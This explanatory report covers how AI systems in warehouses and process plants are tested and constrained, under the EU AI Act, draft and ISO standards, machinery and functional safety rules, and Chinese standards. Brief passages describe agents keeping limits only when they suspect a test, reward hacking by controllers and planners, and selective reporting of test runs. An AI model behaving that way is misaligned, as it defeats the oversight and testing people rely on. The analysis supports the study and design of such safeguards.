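The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test the system itself. Testing must ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the other requirements in the same section of the Act (Article 9(6), consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page). That section includes Articles 14 and 15, so the provider has to test accuracy, robustness, resistance to attack and the oversight functions, even though Article 9 doesn't list them.

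Article 9(8) requires testing before the system goes on the market or into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to the intended purpose. A metric is the quantity that testers measure, such as the share of people the camera system misses. A probabilistic threshold limits how often a failure may occur. Defining both beforehand prevents a provider from choosing a limit to fit the results. But the provider still chooses them, and a regulator who finds the limit too lax would have to argue that it was not appropriate to the intended purpose. Testing in real-world conditions is optional.

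Article 15 sets out what the system must achieve. In the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system needs an "appropriate level" of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. This lets a warehouse compare suppliers, but only if the metrics are informative. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 test images contain a person:

| | People found | False alarms | Images classified correctly |
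|---|---|---|---|
| System X, which never reports anyone | 0 of 100 | 0 | 99% |
| System Y | 98 of 100 | 200 | 98% |

System X has the higher accuracy, at 99 per cent, but a truck relying on it would hit every picker in its path. The useful metric here is recall, the share of people that the system finds, which is 0 per cent for X and 98 per cent for Y. Article 15 requires "relevant" metrics, which should rule out advertising X on its accuracy, but the Act does not specify which metric is relevant to a truck.

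Article 15's robustness provisions require systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. The article doesn't define how to measure resilience, but it requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. It also requires protection, though only "where appropriate", against deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. The Act treats this protection as cybersecurity, whereas machine-learning engineers usually treat resistance to such inputs as a kind of robustness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) aim to bridge such gaps between the law's terms and machine-learning research.

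Both articles will apply directly to the shift scheduler from December 2027, but not to the truck's collision system, which comes under machinery law.

### The European drafts on risk, accuracy and robustness

Clause 8 of prEN 18228, the draft European standard on risk management, covers testing in about three pages. Its subclauses concern the test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and test monitoring and reporting. The published headings do not show which provisions are requirements, but SIST's sample includes definitions of the terms.

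The definition of testing covers activities that help people discover and evaluate the properties of a "test item", such as a requirements document or a user guide. Checking a user guide for mistakes therefore counts as testing. The definition comes from a general software testing standard, where this breadth is normal. Article 9 would still require the provider of a high-risk system to test the system itself.

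A test plan is a document in the provider's risk management file that sets out the objectives, means and schedule of the tests. An inspector should be able to see from it whether the provider fixed its thresholds before or after the first results. Testing in real-world conditions means a temporary trial in the intended place of use, outside a laboratory or simulation. The trial can involve people as subjects, and they may have to give informed consent. If a warehouse tries a new collision system during a night shift, the pickers on that shift could be subjects, and some may find it hard to refuse their employer's request.

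The draft also "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so it gives the provider no number on which to base a test threshold. It has about three pages on how to establish criteria for acceptable risk, and an annex on objective evidence for those criteria. If these provisions are strict, a provider might have to show how it arrived at its threshold, but two providers could still set very different thresholds for similar trucks.

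Standards on accuracy and robustness could narrow that range, but they are further behind. An earlier draft, prEN 18229-2, covered both subjects with what Serbia's standards institute describes as "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular uses. The comment period on it ended in January 2026. The drafters have since split the subjects into Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness. DIN opened its German projects for both on 4 August 2026 and lists no draft of either. According to its abstract on StandICT.eu, a site that tracks standards work, Part 4 will contain requirements as well as guidance, for organisations in any sector. The number prEN 18229-2 now belongs to a draft on transparency, so readers who follow the reference to it in AESIA's non-binding guide on robustness may find the wrong document.

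### Technical methods on offer

Several ISO and IEC documents describe how to test AI, though none is compulsory unless a contract or another standard makes it so. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), explains how to apply an established series of software testing standards to AI systems, and advises testers to choose which tests to run first based on the risks identified. The rest of the 42119 series was under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

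ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers metrics for classification tasks, such as deciding whether a camera image contains a person. A successor in preparation will add other tasks, including regression, where a model predicts a number such as a travel time. Portail Qualité also lists a European draft on the accuracy of computer vision systems, prEN 18281, which may be more useful for trucks and robot arms than any standard written for all sectors.

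The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks, the type of model used in most camera systems. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) gives an overview of existing methods. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a defined range. Part 3 covers statistical methods, which measure how well the network performs on a sample of inputs. It was still a draft in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), and BSI (2026) issued the British version for comment in February.

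The many requirements in Part 3 describe a complete procedure. A company testing its truck's camera system would first define the conditions in which the truck is meant to work and the likely disturbances, such as dust and glare. It would set a threshold for each and justify it in writing. It would then measure how the system performs under each disturbance separately, where possible, and under meaningful combinations, because a system that copes with dust alone and glare alone may fail when they occur together. After deployment, it would regularly collect new data from the warehouse and check them against the same thresholds.

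One of the draft's methods measures how far performance drops when conditions get worse, and treats the system as robust if the drop is smaller than the threshold. This can give a misleading answer for safety. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 percentage points:

| | People found in clean air | People found in dust | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 99.5% | 97.5% | 2 points | Fails |
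| System B | 92% | 91% | 1 point | Passes |

System B passes although it misses 9 per cent of people in dust, compared with 2.5 per cent for system A. A company that wants to prevent collisions needs a limit on the percentage of people missed as well as on the drop.

The draft also requires companies to set thresholds before the assessment, based on the task, the use and good practice. A company that has not set a threshold when it first plans the system must do so during development, taking a baseline performance evaluation into account. This is reasonable for a new technology, when nobody knows what is achievable, but it also lets a developer measure a drop of 6 points, set the threshold at 7 and later pass the formal assessment.

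| Kind of test | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act, high-risk systems | Most relevant technical document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Company's choice | Required, Articles 9 and 15 | TS 4213; prEN 18281 for cameras |
| Robustness | Company's choice | Required, Articles 9 and 15 | 24029 series |
| Scenarios | Company's choice | Not named; real-world testing optional | prEN 18228, clause 8.3, for real-world testing |
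| Adversarial | Company's choice | Follows from Articles 9 and 15, where appropriate | Draft 24029-3; prEN 18282 on cybersecurity |
| Tendencies | Not named | Not named | None; draft 24029-3 on reachability comes closest |

A reachability test checks whether an agent that acts repeatedly can end up in any of a set of states the testers defined in advance. For a truck, one such state might be blocking a fire exit. Like a tendency test, it covers a whole sequence of actions, but it can only find outcomes that someone thought to list.

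### How many trials a rare collision needs

A threshold is of little use unless testers run enough trials to show that the system meets it. Suppose that in each trial a picker steps into a truck's path and the truck has to stop. If the truck fails to stop in a proportion p of trials, its chance of stopping in all of n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, n must be so large that a truck with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean run:

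- (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05
- n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

The testers therefore need about 30,000 encounters without a single failure. For a small failure rate p, the number needed is close to 3 ÷ p. If one failure occurs, they need about 47,000 encounters in total to support the same claim.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is poor for a busy warehouse. If forty trucks each meet a person 50 times a day, there are 2,000 encounters a day, and that rate means a collision every five working days on average. To expect no more than one collision in ten years, at 300 working days a year, the warehouse needs a rate no higher than 1 in 6 million.

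| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 6 million | 18 million | 34 years |

Staging 18 million encounters with a dummy is impractical. Counting real encounters instead would take the forty trucks 30 years and would make the pickers test subjects for that whole time.

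A simulator could run 18 million encounters in an afternoon, but the result would hold only for the simulated truck. If the programmers left out wet floors, the simulation gives no evidence about braking on them. ISO/IEC describes sampling techniques that steer a simulation towards rare failures, so testers need fewer runs to estimate how often these failures happen. It adds that these statistical approaches are not "sound", meaning they can find failures but cannot guarantee that there are none.

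Trials also have to be independent and varied. If a team sends the same dummy into the same aisle 30,000 times under the same lights, most of what it learns applies only to that aisle.

It is more practical to divide the task. If testers show that the camera system misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 people and a separate sensor misses fewer than 1 in 10,000, both should miss the same person less than once in 10 million encounters. That takes about 33,000 trials instead of 30 million, although the combined claim holds with roughly 90 per cent confidence rather than 95. The calculation assumes that the two fail independently. A dust cloud that blinds both would invalidate it, so testers would also have to check for such common causes of failure. This is one reason engineers validate a truck's safety functions separately from its AI.

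A strict test will also reject many good systems. A truck with half the permitted failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a failure, and even a truck with a tenth of the permitted rate fails the test about a quarter of the time. Suppliers will therefore be tempted to repeat failed tests. If a truck exactly at the limit may take the test ten times, it has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once. A report that mentions only the successful attempt would be accurate but misleading. The provisions on test reporting in prEN 18228 could therefore matter more than their length suggests, but they would need to make providers disclose every run.

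Neither Article 9 nor the draft 24029-3 sets a confidence level or a number of trials. A provider could set a threshold of 1 in 10,000, run 100 trials, see no failures and report that the system had met its threshold. But 100 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent.

### The dispute over fixed thresholds

European regulators want standards that lead to verifiable results. The JRC brief calls for "clear and explicit" criteria and warns against requirements that are too abstract or open, and the Commission's checklist calls for reproducible tests. If a provider sets its own limit and then meets it, an authority can check the calculations but learns little about whether the truck is safe. Fixed limits in the standard would also help small suppliers, who may not have a statistician to work out their own.

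Drafters of standards for all sectors reply that the right limit depends on the use, and the warehouse calculation supports them. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means a collision every five working days in the warehouse, but only about one a century in a cold store where a truck meets a person twice a week. A single limit would not suit both sites, and it would be even less suitable for a shift scheduler.

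*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) develops this argument for robustness. A claim that a system is robust is incomplete until someone specifies which aspect of its performance should stay stable, which disturbances it must withstand and where it will operate. In its request, the Commission explicitly recognises that providers need at least a range of technical options to choose from, but according to *Lost in Vagueness*, the planned standards are not yet that detailed. The paper proposes several layers of standards, so that more specific documents can fill in what the general ones leave out.

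The JRC accepts that standards may not be able to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It wants standards to include general requirements for providers to show that their chosen metrics and thresholds are appropriate and effective.

The two positions are therefore closer than they seem. A standard for all sectors can't set the acceptable failure rate, but it could set how providers calculate it. It could require a provider to estimate the number of encounters per year, state how many collisions per year it considers acceptable, and divide the second number by the first. It could also set a 95 per cent confidence level for all providers, since that level doesn't depend on whether the system drives a truck or ranks workers. The objection that limits depend on use doesn't apply to any of these rules.

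It does apply to the acceptable number of collisions, which cannot be calculated from a formula. Under prEN 18228 the provider chooses that number, within whatever process the final text requires. Because the provider also pays for the trials and the pickers are the people who get injured, there is a good case for someone else setting it. A committee writing a standard for one type of machine is better placed to do this than one writing for every sector, and machinery standards already set reliability levels for some safety functions.

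When tests are fixed, suppliers who know exactly which images or scenarios an inspector will use can tune their systems to those and neglect the rest. A standard could partly prevent this by setting the limit and the method but letting the inspector choose new scenarios.

### Systems that keep learning and language-model agents

A test result applies to the version tested. If a truck's model keeps learning after installation and changes every week, each version handles about 12,000 encounters in the forty-truck warehouse before the next one replaces it. Even if no encounter ends in a collision, the result supports only a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 4,000 encounters for that version, and this figure may not hold for the next one.

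Article 15 requires providers of such systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs for later operations. For example, a planner that sends few trucks through aisle 6 collects few records there, so it may never learn that the aisle has become safe. The draft 24029-3 goes further on testing by requiring companies to assess the updated network on both the new and the earlier data and to record the results, at intervals that depend on the risk. The check on earlier data is useful because a truck that adapts to a new layout may get worse in situations it used to handle.

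A simpler solution is to switch off learning during operation. The supplier collects data, trains a new version and tests it before release, so each test result applies to a model that doesn't change while in use. The truck adapts more slowly, but most warehouses could probably accept that for anything that affects braking.

Agents built on language models are harder to test even when the model is fixed. An ordering agent reads messages, consults stock records and places orders, and each step changes its next input. If it has five options at each of 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences. ISO/IEC advises using statistical methods on sequences only when the range of outputs is small enough. It adds that testers can miss sequences that lead to an outcome they are looking for, and that the probability of those missed sequences is hard to assess.

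The system under test is also harder to define. The agent's behaviour depends on the model, the written instructions, the software it is allowed to use and anything it has stored from earlier tasks. If a warehouse gives its agent access to a second supplier's ordering system, the agent has changed even though the model is the same, and earlier test results may no longer apply. The JRC noted in 2024 that existing international standards did not address many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI, and asked for European standards that cover high-risk systems containing general-purpose models.

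Tendency tests are most needed for these agents because their instructions leave them so much latitude. But recent models often suspect that they are being tested, and the calculation of 30,000 trials assumes that a system behaves the same way in trials as it does at work. If an agent keeps to its spending limit only when it suspects a test, more trials of the same kind will not reveal the problem. Testers can make the trials more realistic or examine records of the agent's real orders. A company can also build the limit into the purchasing software, which will reject any order above it whether or not the agent suspects a test.

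## Machine safety rules: stopping and limiting an AI-controlled machine

A spending limit in the purchasing software applies regardless of what the ordering agent has learned to do. Machine builders have protected people in the same way for decades. They assume the main controller will sometimes be wrong and add a separate function that stops the machine when it is.

### How functional safety works

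Functional safety is the part of a machine's overall safety that depends on these protective functions working correctly. On a warehouse truck, a laser scanner detects something in the truck's path, a small safety controller determines that it is too close, and the brakes stop the truck. The route planner and the driving software play no part in this, so the brakes bring the truck to a safe state even if the planner and software command full speed.

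Engineers rate a safety function by how rarely it fails dangerously. It is a dangerous failure if a warehouse truck's brakes don't engage when someone is in the way, but not if its scanner reports an obstacle that isn't there and the truck loses a few seconds by stopping. ISO 13849, the main standard for machine controls, uses performance levels (PL) from a to e. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4.

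| Dangerous failures per hour | At most one failure in | ISO 13849 | IEC 61508 | For functions that rarely have to act: fails on fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours | PL a | – | – |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours | PL b | SIL 1 | 1 demand in 10 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 hours | PL c | SIL 1 | 1 demand in 10 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours | PL d | SIL 2 | 1 demand in 100 |
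| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours | PL e | SIL 3 | 1 demand in 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours | – | SIL 4 | 1 demand in 10,000 |

Under ISO 13849, the designer chooses a performance level (PL) based on how badly the machine could hurt someone, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. PL d is typical for the function that stops a driverless truck. If forty trucks each run 6,000 hours a year, a stop function at the least reliable end of PL d fails dangerously about once every four years across the fleet. Such a failure leads to an accident only if someone is in the truck's way before anyone notices the fault.

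These rates cover random hardware faults, such as a relay's contacts welding together. Software doesn't wear out, so the standards give no comparable rate for its errors. Instead, they prescribe how engineers must specify, write and test it, which becomes a problem when the software is a neural network.

### Stopping a robot or a truck

An emergency stop works only if a person notices the danger and uses it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires one on nearly every machine, but exempts hand-held machines and those where a stop button would not lessen the risk. The device must work in every operating mode and stop the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". Neither the regulation nor ISO 13850 gives a time in seconds. ISO 13850 requires at least performance level (PL) c. It allows a machine to stop either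 by cutting the power at once or by braking under control first, which a crane with a swinging load needs to do, and then cutting the power.

The regulation also states that emergency stops are a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. People notice danger late, and they can misjudge it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety (Bureau of Indian Standards copy), gives the example of a driver who takes over from an automated car because it seems to be going too slowly, without knowing that the road is icy.

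Sensors trigger most stops on industrial robots. In early 2025, ISO 10218 received its first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). The revision increased the number of required safety functions from a few to more than 20, according to a robot maker's article in Machine Design, *Warning! Explicit Content*. The contents list of the final draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2024), separates emergency stops from protective stops. A sensor or an opened gate normally triggers a protective stop. The list also has headings for speed monitoring and for limits on stopping time, stopping distance and the robot's range of movement. The revision sorts robots into two classes for functional safety and adds a maximum-force test for Class I, according to the foreword of an Indian draft, the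 Bureau of Indian Standards' *Robotics — Safety Requirements — Part 1 Industrial Robots* (2024).

When someone is inside the cell teaching the robot its movements at reduced speed, the robot may not exceed 250 millimetres per second, a limit that has been fixed for many years. In automatic operation, the required stopping time depends on where the sensor is. Another standard, ISO 13855, uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If the sensor takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop, a person walks 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres in that time. The sensor must therefore trigger when the person is at least 0.8 metres from the arm's reach, plus an allowance for an outstretched hand.

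Now suppose an AI controller learns to finish more parts by swinging heavier loads faster, so the arm now needs 0.9 seconds to stop. The safe distance doubles to 1.6 metres, but the sensor is still in the same place. A function that limits stopping time prevents this by slowing the arm whenever it could not stop within the set time. The controller can still increase output within that limit.

ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification — Part 4* (2023), covers driverless trucks. Its scope includes the control system even if that is separate from the truck, so software that directs a fleet from a server is not automatically excluded. The standard sets no general stopping time. A truck that detects people has to stop before its rigid parts touch them, and testers check this with two cylinders. One is 200 mm in diameter and 600 mm long and lies across the truck's path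 like a fallen person. The other is 70 mm in diameter and 400 mm high and stands upright like a lower leg.

The condition of the floor and aisles significantly affects safety, so the standard also covers how to prepare the area where the trucks run. It does not cover the extra hazards of freezers, and the scope of the draft revision in ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2026) keeps that exclusion. The operator of a cold store has to assess for itself how frost affects the sensors and brakes.

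### Safety systems in process plants

In a chemical plant, a safe state is harder to reach because cutting the power may leave a hot reaction running. IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for process plants, covers safety instrumented systems, in which instruments measure a quantity such as pressure, a logic unit compares it with a limit, and valves or pumps move the process to a safe state. Engineers often call this kind of automatic link an interlock.

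The time allowed depends on the process. If pressure in a vessel would take 60 seconds to rise from the trip limit to the bursting point, the instruments, logic and valve must together complete the shutdown well within that time.

The standard requires enough separation between the safety system and the ordinary control system that a fault in one doesn't disable the other. It also lets a plant credit the ordinary control system with no more than a tenfold reduction in risk. A company that uses an AI controller in the ordinary control system therefore can't argue that the controller is good enough to make independent protection unnecessary.

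### What the Machinery Regulation demands of self-evolving machines

From January 2027 the Machinery Regulation will add rules for machines that can act with some autonomy and whose behaviour or logic is wholly or partly "self-evolving". Section 1.2.1 of Annex III contains three requirements for their control systems:

- The control system must not cause the machine to perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space".
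- Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for one year.
- It must be possible "at all times to correct the machinery" in order to maintain its inherent safety.

The second requirement covers only software that performs safety functions, so the records would include a camera system's decision not to brake but not a planner's decision to send the truck down a particular aisle. Their only purpose is to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine conforms. They could still supply much of the missing information in the trade unions' example, where a forklift's AI brake fails to detect a colleague and nobody can reconstruct what went wrong. But this provision would give the unions no right to see them.

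The third requirement doesn't specify who must be able to correct the machine, so a software update from the supplier might be enough. The requirement also covers only corrections made for safety, so a supervisor who wants to change an inefficient route can't rely on it.

Another rule in the same section applies to all machines and may matter more for learning systems. The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during the machine's learning phase. A truck must therefore be unable to shrink its detection zone, even if a smaller zone would improve its score.

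The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a truck that keeps learning in the warehouse, but it is less clear whether it covers a truck whose model the supplier trained and then froze, because that truck's behaviour no longer evolves. The annex's general principles refer to hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine after sale, which favours the reading that only machines that keep learning are covered. On that reading, a supplier could avoid the three special requirements by switching off learning before delivery, although the general rules would still apply.

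All these requirements are mandatory, but where the state of the art makes it impossible to meet their aims, the manufacturer must come as close to them as possible.

### How near this comes to a rule on objectives

The words "defined task" are the closest machinery law comes to regulating what an AI system pursues, but they still concern the machine's actions. A truck trained to maximise picks, with no penalty for hard braking, would comply as long as it carried pallets within its permitted area and its safety functions worked.

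The manufacturer also defines the task, and the clause is only as strict as that definition. "Move pallets between the dock and the racks" rules out very little. Adding "at no more than 1 metre per second within 3 metres of a person" rules out much more and gives an inspector a limit to test.

It also catches only machines that go beyond their task. It would miss TR 5469's hypothetical camera, which does too little of its task because it earns rewards by following one person and ignores the rest of the floor.

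The rules on risk assessment have a similar gap. They specifically include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as part of the machine's intended evolution, but reward hacking is unintended and hard to foresee. The manufacturer's general duty to identify hazards could cover it, but the annex does not require anyone to examine the reward.

These rules are still useful to a manufacturer that takes them seriously, because hard limits work even if no one knows what the model has learned. They may prevent collisions and crushed hands better than a rule on training objectives, which an inspector would find hard to enforce. However, they only cover harms for which someone has set a limit.

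### When the safety function is itself learned

In all these arrangements, the AI is outside the safety function. Suppliers have good reasons to include it. A laser scanner stops a truck whether it detects a person or an empty box, while a camera with a neural network could stop the truck only for the person and avoid many unnecessary stops.

According to the European Parliament's summary of the Machinery Regulation, an outside body must assess conformity for six categories of product, including safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning.

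Established functional safety standards mostly do not deal with AI, and some forbid it, as TR 5469 notes. The report sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I can meet the existing standards. A simple formula whose values an engineer sets by hand may qualify.
- Class II can meet them only in part, but engineers can fill the gaps with additional methods, such as further testing.
- Class III has no known methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.

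Deep learning models are likely to be Class II or III. The report's example scheme has no suitable set of methods for Class III technology that could affect a safety function, even indirectly. The scheme also allows learning during operation only where engineers have separated the AI from the safety function well enough that the AI can't affect it. Neither the scheme nor the rest of the report sets requirements.

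Failure rates are hard to apply to a trained network, partly because it fails differently from a component such as a relay. A relay's failure rate depends mostly on the relay itself, so its manufacturer can test thousands of them and publish a figure that holds in most factories. A trained network usually gives the same answer every time it receives the same image. If it misses people in grey overalls against grey racking, it will miss them every time, so its failure rate depends on how often that scene occurs at each site.

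Suppose a camera network misses 1 person in 100,000 encounters, and each miss counts as a dangerous failure. The trucks run 20 hours a day.

| Site | Encounters per truck-hour | Dangerous failures per hour | Level by failure rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy warehouse, 50 encounters a day | 2.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | PL a |
| Cold store, 2 encounters in a six-day week | 0.017 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d |

The same network would reach PL d in one building but only PL a in the busy warehouse. To reach PL d there, it could miss no more than 1 person in 2.5 million. By the rule from the previous section, its supplier would need about 7.5 million encounters without a miss to show this.

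This calculation also assumes that the network misses people at the same rate in the cold store as in the warehouse, but frost on the lens could quickly raise that rate. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, testing can give only a statistical estimate of the maximum error rate, which holds if the test data are similar enough to what the system encounters in use. The network's confidence is a poor warning of errors because image classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

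A strict development process, the usual safeguard for conventional software, is hard to apply to a trained network because there is no written specification to check the network against.

TR 5469 suggests designing the rest of the system to tolerate the network's mistakes. One option is to switch to a simple backup, such as cutting the power, when a monitor detects unfamiliar input or a dangerous output. Another is to use several different networks and compare their outputs. A third is a "safety cage", a conventional function that keeps the AI's commands within a safe range.

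A cage is difficult to build. A truck at full speed doesn't stop as soon as the cage reduces the commanded speed to zero, so the limits must account for momentum and take effect early. But if they are too tight, the system behaves like the limiter and the company gains nothing from the AI.

ISO and IEC are turning this material into a technical specification, TS 22440. According to DIN, Part 1 will set requirements for using AI in safety functions, for using conventional functions to keep an AI system safe, and for using AI tools to develop safety functions. Companies are meant to use it alongside the existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance on the same subjects, and Part 3 will give examples. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence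 — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Until Part 1 is finished, a supplier with a machine-learned safety function has to persuade an assessor case by case.

### A distillation column under reinforcement learning

An AI controller can work inside conventional limits, as one did at a Japanese chemical plant owned by the materials company JSR. A reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and error to earn a reward, controlled a distillation column there for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The control-equipment maker Yokogawa had developed the algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa (2022) is the companies' account of the run.

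A distillation column separates liquids by boiling them. The two substances in this column had similar boiling points, so rain or snow could easily upset the separation by suddenly changing the air temperature. Conventional automatic control couldn't handle this, so experienced operators judged how far to open the valves and entered the settings by hand.

The AI had to keep the liquid in the column at a suitable level, keep the product within specification and use as much waste heat as possible in place of fresh energy. These aims can conflict, since a column with less heat may separate the liquids less well. Yokogawa says one of the algorithm's strengths is handling conflicting targets. The announcement describes the aims but not the reward function, so outsiders can't tell how much product quality the system would have given up to save a given amount of energy.

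The project took 18 months, and most of the precautions came before the AI controlled a valve. The team built a simulation from the plant's design data and trained the AI in it. This avoided a danger that TR 5469 warns about, a system trying random actions while connected to a hazardous process. The engineers then checked the finished model against past operating data, including how it would have acted when problems occurred. They also ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions.

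They connected it to the column only after that, through the plant's existing control system. The existing interlocks stayed in place, the control system worked alongside the emergency shutdown equipment, and the companies had a plan for an AI malfunction. People monitored the column, but the companies reported that "basically, no human intervention was required". All the product met the standard for shipment.

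The evidence supports the claim that reinforcement learning worked safely on one column for 35 winter days, with protection that engineers had designed for human operators. The companies concluded more broadly that it can be used safely in a real plant. Their account omits how often the process came near a limit and whether an interlock acted. If the interlocks never had to act, the test provides little evidence about whether they would have contained a bad decision.

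The system went on to control the column for almost a year, including the summer, according to the trade magazine Process Worldwide. Yokogawa (2023) announced in March that the plant, by then owned by ENEOS Materials, had officially adopted the system. Yokogawa has also launched a commercial service that runs the algorithm on small controllers installed near the equipment. A later customer story, Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, describes AI control at the plant as normal practice. All of this information comes from the companies or from reports of their announcements.

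An AI controller's reward can affect safety even when the interlocks perform as rated. Suppose an interlock fails on 1 demand in 200, which is within SIL 2. If operators let the pressure reach the trip limit once in ten years, the interlock will fail to prevent an accident about once in 2,000 years. If an AI controller saves energy by running closer to the limit and reaches it once a year, that becomes about once in 200 years, so the accident is ten times as frequent with the same interlock. TR 5469 mentions this kind of indirect effect, where AI changes how often a safety system has to act. To allow for it, an engineer has to estimate how the controller will behave, and its reward is an obvious place to start.

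### What an interlock cannot catch

An interlock needs a measurable quantity, a limit and an action that makes things safe. Many ways an AI controller can do harm lack at least one of these.

Suppose a column's product must be at least 99 per cent pure and starts at 99.6. Slightly less heat earns the controller a slightly higher reward, so it reduces the heat, and purity falls by 0.01 percentage points a day. The product fails its specification after 60 days. A 35-day trial would have ended before then, with good results. Pressure, temperature and liquid level stay normal throughout, so no interlock acts. Shutting the column down would be a poor remedy anyway, because the plant needs regular laboratory samples and someone to check them for a trend.

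An unfair workload is harder to detect. A planner rewarded for picks per hour may learn to assign the longest walks and heaviest boxes to a picker who never complains. Even if each trip is safe and every truck stops when it should, the picker could develop a bad back within months. No sensor measures this, and there is no obvious limit at which a machine should stop.

The Machinery Regulation addresses work of this kind in its section on ergonomics. Manufacturers must reduce operators' fatigue and stress to the minimum possible, taking into account principles that include "avoiding a machine-determined work rate" and avoiding monitoring that needs long concentration. This requirement comes closer to limiting what a planner may pursue than anything in the rules on self-evolving machines. But the regulation defines operators as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or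 move a machine, so a picker who walks the aisles on instructions from a headset may not qualify, though a worker who loads a robot at a packing station should. If the planner is sold as software on its own, its supplier can also argue that it isn't machinery.

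## What Chinese standards ask for

In a Chinese warehouse, the same planner could keep giving the heaviest boxes to a picker who doesn't complain. China's documents on industrial AI probably wouldn't prevent this, because most of them cover how well a system performs. Provisions on human control appear mainly in a policy on AI agents and in rules on ethics review, which apply far beyond factories and warehouses.

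### Who writes them

The national AI subcommittee, SAC/TC28/SC42, belongs to the Standardization Administration of China and has gained influence in its ISO and IEC counterpart. By mid-2025 it had developed more than 80 national and industry standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) set up its own AI committee, MIIT/TC1, at the end of 2024. A year later it had more than 800 member organisations and eight working groups, and 88 of its standards had passed working-group review. SESEC thinks the two committees may compete, which could leave a robot maker with two sets of tests for one product.

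A third committee, TC260, writes cybersecurity standards. Much of its work concerns *anquan*, which means both safety from accidents and security against attacks. A heading with this word may refer to a robot hitting someone, a hacker stealing data, or both, and readers have to check the clause underneath to tell which. In December 2025, MIIT added a committee for humanoid robots, MIIT/TC8.

Ministries also issue industry standards, which are recommended, and trade associations can publish their own voluntary standards. In general, only national standards can be mandatory.

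A vice minister said in August 2026 that China had nearly 200 key AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). Smart manufacturing, which overlaps with AI, has its own guide, 工业和信息化部's *国家智能制造标准体系建设指南（2024 版）* (2025). SESEC's *China Released Research Report on Intelligent Manufacturing Standardization (2025)* counts 480 national standards for smart manufacturing.

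### From the 2024 guide to "AI + manufacturing"

MIIT and three other bodies issued the overall plan for AI standards, *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*, in 2024. It set a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026 and divided the field into seven groups. Agents and embodied AI (AI that acts through a robot's body) come under key technologies, production under a group for manufacturing, and smart logistics under industry applications. Safety and governance form a separate group, so a committee writing a standard for production scheduling can reasonably assume that someone else is handling human control.

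According to the guide's short descriptions, testing and evaluation standards would cover the maturity of the technology, how well the parts of a system fit together, the development of the industry and the capabilities of companies. Machine learning standards would cover training data, data preparation, model formats and performance. The description of these standards includes reinforcement learning but doesn't mention the reward function.

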